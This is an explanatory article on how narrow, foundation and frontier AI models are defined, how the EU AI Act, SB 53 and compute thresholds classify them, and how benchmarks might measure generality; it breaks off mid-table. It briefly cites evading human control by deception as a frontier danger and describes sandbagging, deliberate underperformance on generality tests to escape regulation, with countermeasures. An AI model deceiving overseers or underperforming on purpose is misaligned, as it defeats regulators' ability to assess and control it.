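# Narrow, foundation and frontier AI models: how the categories are defined and where regulation draws the lines

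## What narrow, foundation and frontier models are

Narrow, foundation and frontier models are overlapping categories of artificial intelligence (AI) model. A narrow model performs one task or a small family of tasks, such as transcribing speech or forecasting weather. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many tasks. A frontier model, in ordinary use, is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

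Whether a company must by law report an incident or publish a risk assessment can depend on which of these categories its model falls into. The European Union's AI Act regulates companies that supply "general-purpose AI models", a category close to foundation models, and imposes heavier duties for an upper tier of these models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. As of May 2026, no US federal law regulated the development of frontier models, according to *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026). The categories are an awkward basis for legal duties because different people introduced the names at different times to describe different things.

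### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained core of a piece of software. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, the fixed plan a computer follows to combine those numbers with an input and produce an output. An AI system is the model plus the parts around it, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes roughly these definitions, after a review that screened 896 academic papers and covered more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The review found nearly twice as many definitions of "system" and related terms as of "model" (83 versus 43), and the definitions of "model" often described it only as part of a system.

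ChatGPT is a system, and in early 2023 the model inside it was GPT-3.5. The difference mattered in Italy that year, when the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that this changed the system, but the personal data may have stayed embedded in the model.

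The AI Act also distinguishes providers, which develop and supply a model or system, from deployers, which use one in their own activity. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a law firm that drafts letters with it is a deployer. American laws and much of the research literature use "developer" for roughly what the EU calls a provider. Many companies fall in between because they build their own system on somebody else's model. Sun and colleagues describe one such case, in which a Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that parts of the system around the model had led it to produce the material.

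Training a model means adjusting its parameters repeatedly to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Sexton compares measuring compute to counting how many times the beads move on an abacus. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the California and New York laws. Ten thousand such chips running in parallel without a pause would need 116 days.

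Once a model exists, developers can change it or copy its abilities for far less than it cost to build. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specific data set. OpenAI made the ChatGPT models by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned Meta's LLaMa model on sample answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, spending less than $600 in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the result, Alpaca, as an example of how fast abilities spread, but adds that later research found the method does not fully match the larger model.

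### Where the names come from

Researchers used "narrow" to distinguish the AI they had, which could play chess or read handwriting, from artificial general intelligence, a machine that could take on any intellectual task a person can. The word's meaning therefore depends on what it is contrasted with. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher, contrasted "narrow" with "wide" AI in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (2021), a commentary that Stanford published. He wrote that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word, had so far shown their power only in narrow settings. Regulators now treat the same family of models as the standard example of generality.

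The term "foundation model" has a much clearer origin. In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers, most of them at Stanford, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a report on a kind of model that was becoming dominant in their field. The report defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of further tasks. The training generally uses self-supervision, in which the exercise comes from the data itself. For example, a program hides a word in a sentence and the model has to predict it, so nobody needs to label examples by hand. The report's examples were BERT, a language model that Google used in its search engine; GPT-3, from OpenAI; and CLIP, which links images with text.

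By 2021 almost every leading language program was adapted from one of a few models, so an improvement in one of those models helped everything built on it, and a flaw spread the same way. Bommasani and colleagues called this homogenisation. It was why they cared about the category, and they wanted a name that conveyed it. The existing names did not. "Language model" left out images and proteins, and "self-supervised model" described only the training technique. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes several weeks of debate and a tournament among candidates that included "polymodel", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". The group chose "foundation" because a foundation comes first and is useless until somebody builds on it.

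The Stanford group rejected the name "general-purpose model", among others, because they thought it captured the models' many uses but not their unfinished character. The EU chose nearly the same term. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, with a legal test for how general a model must be. The Stanford definition concerns how a developer made the model and what others can make from it, whereas the EU's concerns what the model can do. In practice, the two cover mostly the same models. By July 2023, the EU's usage was familiar enough that Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" to prevent confusion.

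Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched news and journal databases for the phrase "frontier AI" and found that it began to appear around 2018, quite often in Chinese sources. "Frontier" was then a neutral word for new and advanced, as it is in "frontier technology". In March 2018, for instance, *China Daily* reported the science minister's plans for research on "frontier AI-related science issues". Anderljung and colleagues later gave the word a different meaning, defining a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, mounting cyberattacks that cause catastrophic harm, and evading human control by deception.

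Their usage caught on quickly. In April 2023 the British government had announced £100 million for a "Foundation Model Taskforce". By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and was using a definition of frontier AI that closely followed theirs.

### Breadth, method, rank and danger

These terms describe different properties, so a model can rate high on one and low on another. "Narrow" and "general-purpose" describe the range of tasks a model can do. "Foundation" describes how a model is built, with broad training first and adaptation afterwards. "Frontier" usually describes how a model ranks against other models, but Anderljung and colleagues use it to describe danger.

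AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2020, is a very narrow model that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was the first program to do so regularly with atomic accuracy. It is not a foundation model, because DeepMind built it for that one job. A narrow model can still be a foundation model, however. Bommasani and Liang count some protein models as foundation models because developers can adapt them to many tasks, even though nobody could use one to write a letter. AlphaFold 2 was the best in the world at its task, but it is not a frontier model under the usual definitions, which cover only general-purpose models. It appears to pose little danger, but other narrow models can be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues recount that when researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, it returned over 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical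 weapons.

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, is a general model that became famous for doing a passable job on many tasks OpenAI had never explicitly trained it for. The method used to build it makes it a typical foundation model. It is no longer at the frontier, and it probably lost that position earlier than outsiders could have known. DeepMind published Gopher, which beat GPT-3 on a wide range of benchmarks, in December 2021, but documentation suggests that DeepMind already had the model in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3's announcement. GPT-3 also ranks low on danger by the 2023 standard. Anderljung and colleagues judged that even the stronger models then on the market did not yet appear to have capabilities as severe as those they had in mind. A model can still do plenty of harm without meeting that standard. When researchers gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence containing the word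 "Muslims", it continued with violent language more than 60% of the time, according to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a leading model of late 2026. It is a foundation model with very large breadth, and it ranks at or near the top. For example, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used it to put a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow into a form that a computer can check, which took 17 hours. Its danger is harder to place exactly, but it must be well above GPT-3's. Sexton reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already restricting access to their latest models in the spring of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, because of those models' skill at cyberattack and defence.

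Time affects the scales differently. GPT-3 will always be a foundation model, because nothing can change how OpenAI trained it. A model's rank, however, falls as better models appear. Sexton's memo of May 2026 listed seven frontier models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and GPT-6 Astra had overtaken that generation by the end of the year. A model's danger does not necessarily fall with its rank. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so after ten better models have appeared. It may even become more dangerous with age, because users go on finding prompts, tools and fine-tuning methods that raise its abilities. Defences can reduce the danger, as when companies patch the software flaws that a model is good at finding. A rule based on rank will therefore sometimes stop applying to a model that is still dangerous.

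### Four definitions of the frontier

Ravindran and colleagues observe that frontier AI has no single agreed definition. Statutory definitions are mostly based on training compute. Outside the statutes, Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by how dangerous they are, while at least three other definitions go by how models rank against one another. One is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Another is in *Our mission*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. The most recent is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for independent auditors to examine the leading companies from the inside.

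The last column of the table applies each definition to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI announced in April 2026, as things stood in December 2026.

| Source | What makes a model frontier | What it competes against | GPT-5.5 in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anderljung and colleagues | A highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities | Nothing; the test is danger | Yes, on a cautious reading |
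| Seoul commitments | A highly capable general-purpose model or system that matches or exceeds the most advanced models | The best of today | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | A general-purpose model that outperforms every other model in wide deployment for at least 12 months | Widely deployed models at least a year old | Yes |
| Brundage and colleagues | A general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art | The best of a year ago | Yes |

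The Seoul wording is the strictest if read literally. A model that was among the best in May no longer qualifies by December, because GPT-6 Astra is better, and a company half a year behind its rivals might never have a frontier model. Presumably nobody who signed the commitments meant that. The Forum's first description was even narrower. Nerlich notes that at the Forum's founding, the four companies spoke of models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, a description that no existing model can meet. The Forum uses its later definition to decide who may join, and deliberately made it broad so that more companies could contribute.

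Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier at a given time if its score at least equals the best that any model had reached a year earlier. The Forum's rule is similar, but the model must beat the earlier best score, and only widely deployed models count towards that score. A model that a company keeps for internal use therefore doesn't raise the Forum's threshold, whereas Brundage and colleagues' wording doesn't exclude such models. A model can also qualify under the Forum's rule through its performance on tests of high-risk capabilities. Brundage and colleagues use only general benchmarks, and they concede that this misses a system with a dangerous speciality and mediocre general scores. Under either rule, GPT-5.5 should remain a frontier model until about the spring of 2027.

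A fixed lag of a year would also make the number of regulated models depend on the pace of progress, which has no obvious connection with how many models need watching. Many models fit between S(t − 1) and S(t) when scores rise quickly, but if progress slows, the gap shrinks and, as Brundage and colleagues warn, very few systems remain in scope.

The definition by danger avoids these problems but is the hardest to apply. Anderljung and colleagues say that they do not know where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" lies and that their definition is too imprecise for a regulation. They chose "could have" over "has" because many of the precautions they propose come before anyone has tested the model. To find models that could be dangerous, they suggest looking for those that advance the state of the art, starting with models above some very large amount of training compute, and a footnote mentions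 10^26 FLOP. Each of these two proxies for danger makes the category easier to administer but introduces some error.

Their definition also excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. They argue that someone who builds a model to maximise a compound's toxicity intends the harm or at least foresees it, so more targeted laws fit that case better.

### The dispute over the words

Critics have objected to both "foundation" and "frontier" as promotional. The argument over "foundation" began within days of the Stanford report. Google had fired Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute about a paper on large language models, and such models were still a sensitive subject. Tech Brew reported that some critics saw the new name as an attempt to give the models a fresh start, while others thought it gave them too much credit. Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio,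 in *In response to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021), remarked that the new name described kinds of model that already existed. Malik called language models useful but "castles in the air", without the grounding in sight and movement that a real foundation for intelligence would need.

Percy Liang, who directed the Stanford centre behind the report, replied that a foundation can be a bad one and that these were in fact shaky. Bommasani and Liang added that they had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because they did not claim that the models were the basis of AI as a whole. They conceded that a new name might obscure earlier criticism of language models, but thought it should sharpen that criticism, because a defect matters more in a model that other systems depend on. This seems a fair answer to Malik, who doubted that the models would lead to general intelligence,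 since developers plainly build on them whether or not they do. It is a less convincing answer to the charge that the name is promotional, since few people who hear the word "foundation" think of a shaky one.

Critics of the term "frontier" object partly to who chose it. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible innovation, objected that ministers had let the industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich's search shows that the phrase is older, but Stilgoe had a point about the definition, because several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier object to the metaphor itself in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024). They argue that talk of an open frontier in American history gave settlers permission to seize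 land and break rules, and they see AI companies treating copyrighted data and low-paid data workers in the same spirit.

Gina Helfrich, as summarised by Ravindran and colleagues, goes further and objects that "frontier AI" is hype about something hypothetical and draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The charge of hype was stronger in 2023, when the people who proposed the definition said that no deployed model seemed dangerous enough to meet it. It is much weaker now that companies restrict access to some of their models because of the harm those models can do to other people's computers. The concern about attention still stands, because it does not depend on whether the danger is real.

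Those who defend the word "frontier" mostly do so on practical grounds, since a law that puts duties on the most advanced models needs a name for them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what term to use for ai in different policy contexts*, recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment, but warns against governing only those. Sexton is impatient with the search for a technically correct definition and would rather ask which policy catches the most worrying capabilities without hampering development. Even some critics of the industry want more categories. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that "AI" is not a single thing, and that regulators have to distinguish the different kinds of system to address the harms of each. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, shares the premise that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies.

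The practical argument shows that a law needs some name for the group, but not that it needs this one. The AI Act uses neither of the disputed words, and calls a model in its upper tier a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

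## Deciding whether a model is general-purpose or narrow

A company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU has to document it for regulators and for the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The supplier of a narrow model has none of these duties, although other parts of the AI Act may still cover the system around it. Fines for a breach can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests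 for information*. Developers have to classify their own models before any regulator does, so they need a test they can apply.

### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of systems or applications by its developer or other companies. The definition includes models trained with self-supervision on large amounts of data, but models made by other methods can also qualify. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

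The article does not quantify "significant" or "wide". The nearest thing to a number is in recital 98, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, which help with interpretation but do not create duties by themselves. Under this recital, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, "should be considered" general and competent enough. The recital does not specify how much data counts as large, as the AI Office pointed out in April 2025 in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*.

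The missing half of the recital matters because the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much training a model has had. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes eight widely used models without naming them. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Model C has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, against 7.5 × 10^22 for Model A. A rule based only on parameters would include Model A and leave out Model C, even though Model C took nearly twice as much computing to train.

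### The 10^23 criterion

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 combine a model's size and the amount of its training data into one measure, training compute. This is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and a developer can estimate it from the hardware used or from the model's design. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute is more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (written or spoken), or images or video from text. The Commission counts computer code as text.

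The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from the eight models in the annex, which the European Commission chose because they have very roughly a billion parameters each. Their training compute runs from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only Model A falls below the threshold. In April, the AI Office had proposed 10^22, based on a set of reference models that included several smaller ones. The Commission later dropped the smaller models because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it thought they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The threshold therefore rose tenfold because officials changed the comparison models, not because of new evidence about when generality appears.

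Fewer models qualify as a result, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), but many still do. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that level of compute and another 126 that might reach it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The criterion includes the kind of output as well as compute because some models use a great deal of compute for one job. The European Commission argues that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It concedes that image and video generators usually do less, but includes them because they can serve many different visual purposes. The April draft covered only text and images, so a speech model would have had to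 qualify through its benchmark results, and the draft gave an example of one that did.

The Commission does not appear to have revised any of this in 2026. At the beginning of May, its download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), was still dated 18 July 2025 and offered no later version. On 30 July 2026, *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, gave 10^23 as the current threshold. It dated the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. These look like slips, since the consultation opened in April 2025 and the guidelines followed that July.

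The Act itself changed in 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the amendment as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Mayer Brown lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, and several smaller changes, but no change to the definition of a general-purpose model. The European Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes it necessary.

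### Models that the criterion misplaces

The Commission calls the criterion "indicative". In exceptional cases, a model can meet it but lack the generality required of a general-purpose AI model, or miss it but still qualify because it has that generality. The legal test remains Article 3(63), which only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret authoritatively. The guidelines do not bind providers, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

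In its April draft, the AI Office described the threshold as a rebuttable presumption, like the Act's presumption for the upper tier at 10^25 FLOP. The final wording is softer, but the change may make little practical difference, because a developer that considers its large language model narrow will need evidence for that under either wording.

The European Commission illustrates the criterion with ten hypothetical models, one in scope and nine outside it. The table shows six of the ten.

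| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Very likely |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes, in the Commission's view | No |
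| Weather modelling | 10^24 | No | No |

Six of the nine models outside the scope meet the criterion but are excluded because they can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. Three of the six are in the table. The others are a model that reads text aloud, one that fills in damaged parts of images, and one that makes sound effects.

The image examples contain a small mistake. The Commission says an upscaler meets the criterion because it "can generate images", but the criterion requires generating images from text, and an upscaler starts from another image. The April draft covered any model that generates images, so the Commission probably carried the reasoning over from there. The mistake doesn't change the classification, because an upscaler is narrow.

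A more serious gap is that the Commission gives no example of a general-purpose model below 10^23 FLOP. The rule allows for one, and a small model distilled from a much stronger one is an obvious candidate, but its developer has little guidance. The final version also omits the draft's most interesting case, a model trained only on code. The AI Office thought the developer of such a model could rebut the presumption, since coding is a narrow set of tasks. But building a website, cleaning up a company's accounts and looking for security flaws are different jobs, even though all three can be described as coding. Because the models of late 2026 do much of their work by writing and running programs, a general rule that coding is narrow would be hard to defend.

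#### A narrow model with a language interface

A developer who checks only the criterion can misclassify the music model. It takes instructions in ordinary language and sings words, and its training compute is ten times the threshold, so it looks like a general-purpose model on every easily checked point. It is not one, because nobody can get it to do anything except make music. The sound-effects model can even produce speech, but the speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. In that example, the European Commission is in effect applying its own test, which is to give the model tasks outside its speciality and see how it performs.

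A product is harder to classify when it contains more than one model. A weather service that answers questions in plain English might use a forecasting model to predict the weather and a language model to turn the forecast into sentences. The first is narrow and the second is probably general-purpose. Whoever classifies the service has to assess each model separately, because the definition applies to models rather than to systems such as the service.

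#### A general model sold for one use

Whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do, not on how its provider advertises it. Suppose that a company trains a large language model and sells it only as a tool for summarising insurance claims. The model is still general-purpose if it can also translate contracts and write poems, because the definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Even a model fine-tuned to be particularly good at a specific task may be general enough to qualify, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models.

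Lawyers who know the rest of the Act could easily get this wrong, because whether a system is high-risk depends heavily instead on its "intended purpose", which the provider sets out in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Mayer Brown explains that under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A provider can therefore narrow a system's purpose by describing it carefully, but this does not work for a model's abilities.

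An instruction to answer only questions about insurance doesn't narrow the model either, because the instruction is part of the system and someone else could remove it. Further training that destroyed the model's other abilities would narrow it, and a technical lock might too. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a 2025 study discussed below, mentions cryptographic methods that could tie a model to a single device or application. A model locked this way might be as capable as any other, but it would be hard to say that it can be integrated into a variety of systems.

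Most companies that sell a specialised tool did not train the model inside it. Freshfields explains that the company that supplied the model is usually the provider of the general-purpose model, and the company that built the tool is the provider of an AI system.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 has a comparable first step. To count as a foundation model, a model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The first and third conditions resemble the 2021 Stanford definition, and the second adds generality. The law sets no numerical threshold for any of the three, and California has no guidance equivalent to the 10^23 criterion.

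The two definitions could classify the same model differently. California's refers to what the developer designed the model to do, whereas the EU's refers to what the model can do, so a model that turned out more versatile than its developer intended fits the EU definition better. In California, the code-only model would qualify only if a data set made up entirely of code counts as "broad", however many tasks the model can do. In the EU, broad training data is only evidence of generality.

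Few companies have reason to argue about this yet, because SB 53's duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is a thousand times the EU's figure for general-purpose models, and nearly every model at that scale is general-purpose. The vagueness would begin to matter if a developer used that much compute to train a specialised model, for instance in biology, and said it had never designed the model for generality.

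### Measuring generality with tests

Training compute only indirectly indicates what a model can do. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a model's abilities directly. The study was written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which had assembled a pool of 15 outside experts to advise on the Act's categories. The study is not official policy. The AI Office had judged in April 2025 that benchmarks were still too immature to determine whether a model is general-purpose, and the guidelines leave them as a possibility for the future.

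The evaluators must first decide which tools to permit and give every model the same ones, because a model with a calculator or a web search can do things that it could not do alone. They then exclude models, such as upscalers and chess programs, that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.

The remaining models take tests in four "cognitive domains". Burden and colleagues picked these from a list of 14 that earlier researchers had drawn up, partly on the basis of theories of human intelligence:

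- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a stream of information
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding ideas and putting them into words or another form
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples and instructions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

The ten domains left out include navigation, physical movement, and visual and auditory processing. The paper acknowledges that a different selection might be just as defensible. The chosen domains suit language models best. The Commission counts a text-to-image model as potentially general-purpose, but it is not obvious how such a model would show that it can reason about logic.

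#### How a model gets its score

A simple average of benchmark results would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how easy they are to pass by guessing. Burden and colleagues therefore use a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which starts from individual questions. It includes more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks, and a language model has used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question requires. For example, a question might require hardly any searching but a lot of reasoning.

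To find a model's score for reasoning, the evaluators sort the questions by how much reasoning they demand. At each level, they discard questions that demand a higher level of any other ability, because a wrong answer might then have nothing to do with reasoning. They then calculate the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly. This share falls as the questions get harder, and the score is the level at which it reaches 50%. A model that answered 80% correctly at level 3, 60% at level 4 and 40% at level 5 would score about 4.5.

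The levels are not yet tied to any measure a legislator would recognise. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate them against people, so that a level 3 question would be one that one person in 1,000 can answer, and a level 4 question one that one person in 10,000 can. Doing this directly would be expensive at the top of the scale, because confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would take something like 100,000 people. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting experts for the hardest ones.

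#### From four scores to a verdict

The last step is to decide from the domain scores whether the model is general-purpose. One way is to average the scores and compare the result with a cut-off. High scores offset low ones most in the arithmetic mean, less in the geometric mean and least in the harmonic mean. For example, a model that scored 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth would have an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5.

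Burden and colleagues tried this on 15 language models. The table shows the results for nine of them and how each would be classified by its arithmetic mean at three cut-offs. The "R1-distilled" models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Cut-off 3.5 | Cut-off 4.0 | Cut-off 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
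| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.34 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.09 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.64 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
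| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.58 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024 and the distilled models from January 2025. Today's leading models would presumably pass at any of these cut-offs, but the results still show how the method behaves.

At a cut-off of 4.0, the distilled model with 14 billion parameters counts as general-purpose, but Llama 3.1, with 29 times as many, does not. GPT-4o also falls short on all three averages in Burden and colleagues' table, although it was the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and people used it for practically everything. Burden and colleagues nevertheless write in their text that GPT-4o passes at 4.0, and they use it to argue for that cut-off, as an example of a model that people intuitively regard as general-purpose.

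There are other reasons to think 4.0 is too high. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for the Act to presume that the model belongs in the upper tier of general-purpose models. A test that classifies it as not general-purpose is therefore inconsistent with what the legislators meant. The Commission evidently meant to include far weaker models too. Model H in its annex, with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on H100 chips, appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, and the tuned version of that model scored 1.61. And if the human calibration worked as planned, a cut-off of 4.0 would require a level of performance that only one person in 10,000 can reach, which is far more than "competently" normally means.

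Burden and colleagues leave the choice of cut-off to the authorities. Their main finding is that the cut-off matters much more than the averaging formula. Of the 15 models, eight pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The cut-off would have to drop to about 2.25 to include GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 12 models pass at that level. Switching between the three averages doesn't change the result for any model at any of the 17 cut-offs they tried, from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25.

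This second result probably reflects the sample more than the formulas. All 15 are language models with fairly even abilities, so their averages come out close together. The models that are hard to classify have uneven abilities, like the imaginary model above, which passes at 4.0 by one formula and fails badly by another. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that the averages would diverge for models with a marked weakness. But they tested no transcription model, music generator or code-only model, so although the study shows how to rank general models by ability, it remains uncertain how well the method would separate them from narrow ones.

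They also consider a rule that doesn't use averages and instead requires a model to reach the cut-off in a minimum number of domains. Requiring every domain would exclude models that fall short in only one, so they suggest something like three out of four. For models near the cut-off, the number of domains required can again decide whether they count as general-purpose.

#### Scores near the line

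Four of the 15 models have averages between 3.63 and 3.90. A cut-off of 3.6 includes all four, while 3.75 includes only one of them, GPT-4o. Raising the cut-off by 0.15 therefore reclassifies three models from two families, and nobody could explain to their developers what those three lack that the others have.

Differences this small may also come from how evaluators run the test. Prompt wording, sampling settings and the available tools can all affect a score, and a model may have seen some of the questions in training. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but here they have a reason to make the model underperform, which Burden and colleagues call sandbagging, because a low score would spare them the paperwork. Their precautions include running the tests in controlled conditions, rewording questions and renewing the test set regularly, but they concede that small changes near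 the threshold are hard to deal with and that developers could exploit them.

Compute figures have a milder version of this problem. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and Model B in its annex comes out at almost exactly 10^23 FLOP. But a model's training compute doesn't change with the wording of a prompt, and a developer can estimate it before training has finished. That helps the hundreds of companies that have to ask whether the rules apply to them considerably, and it seems a good enough reason to start with compute. Tests of ability are more useful when a developer says that its large model is narrow or a regulator suspects that a small one is general. The cut-off score in those cases could be indicative, like the Commission's cut-off for compute, so that a score just below or above it, such as 3.9 or 4.1, would lead to a closer look at what the model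 can do.

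## Estimating how much computing power went into training a model

Three amounts of training compute now have legal consequences: 10^23 FLOP for the EU's general-purpose category, 10^25 for its upper tier, and 10^26 for frontier models in California. A developer can estimate its model's total from the model's size and training data or from the chips used to train it. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines.

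### From parameters and tokens

The first method needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, in which the training program works out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because, at every layer, the program has to calculate both how to correct the parameters and what error to pass back to the layer before.

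Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's upper threshold and a little over a third of California's.

The formula leaves out some computation, mainly the comparisons a language model makes between each token and the rest of the text, which grow with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates the effect for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the model's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% used passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula.

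Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their parts. For these models, the formula needs the number of active parameters, meaning those used for a given token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active. Using the total would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10^24, and would wrongly place the model far above the EU's upper threshold.

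The table adds a newer model, GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. All three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The inputs are the developers' own figures.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimate (FLOP) |
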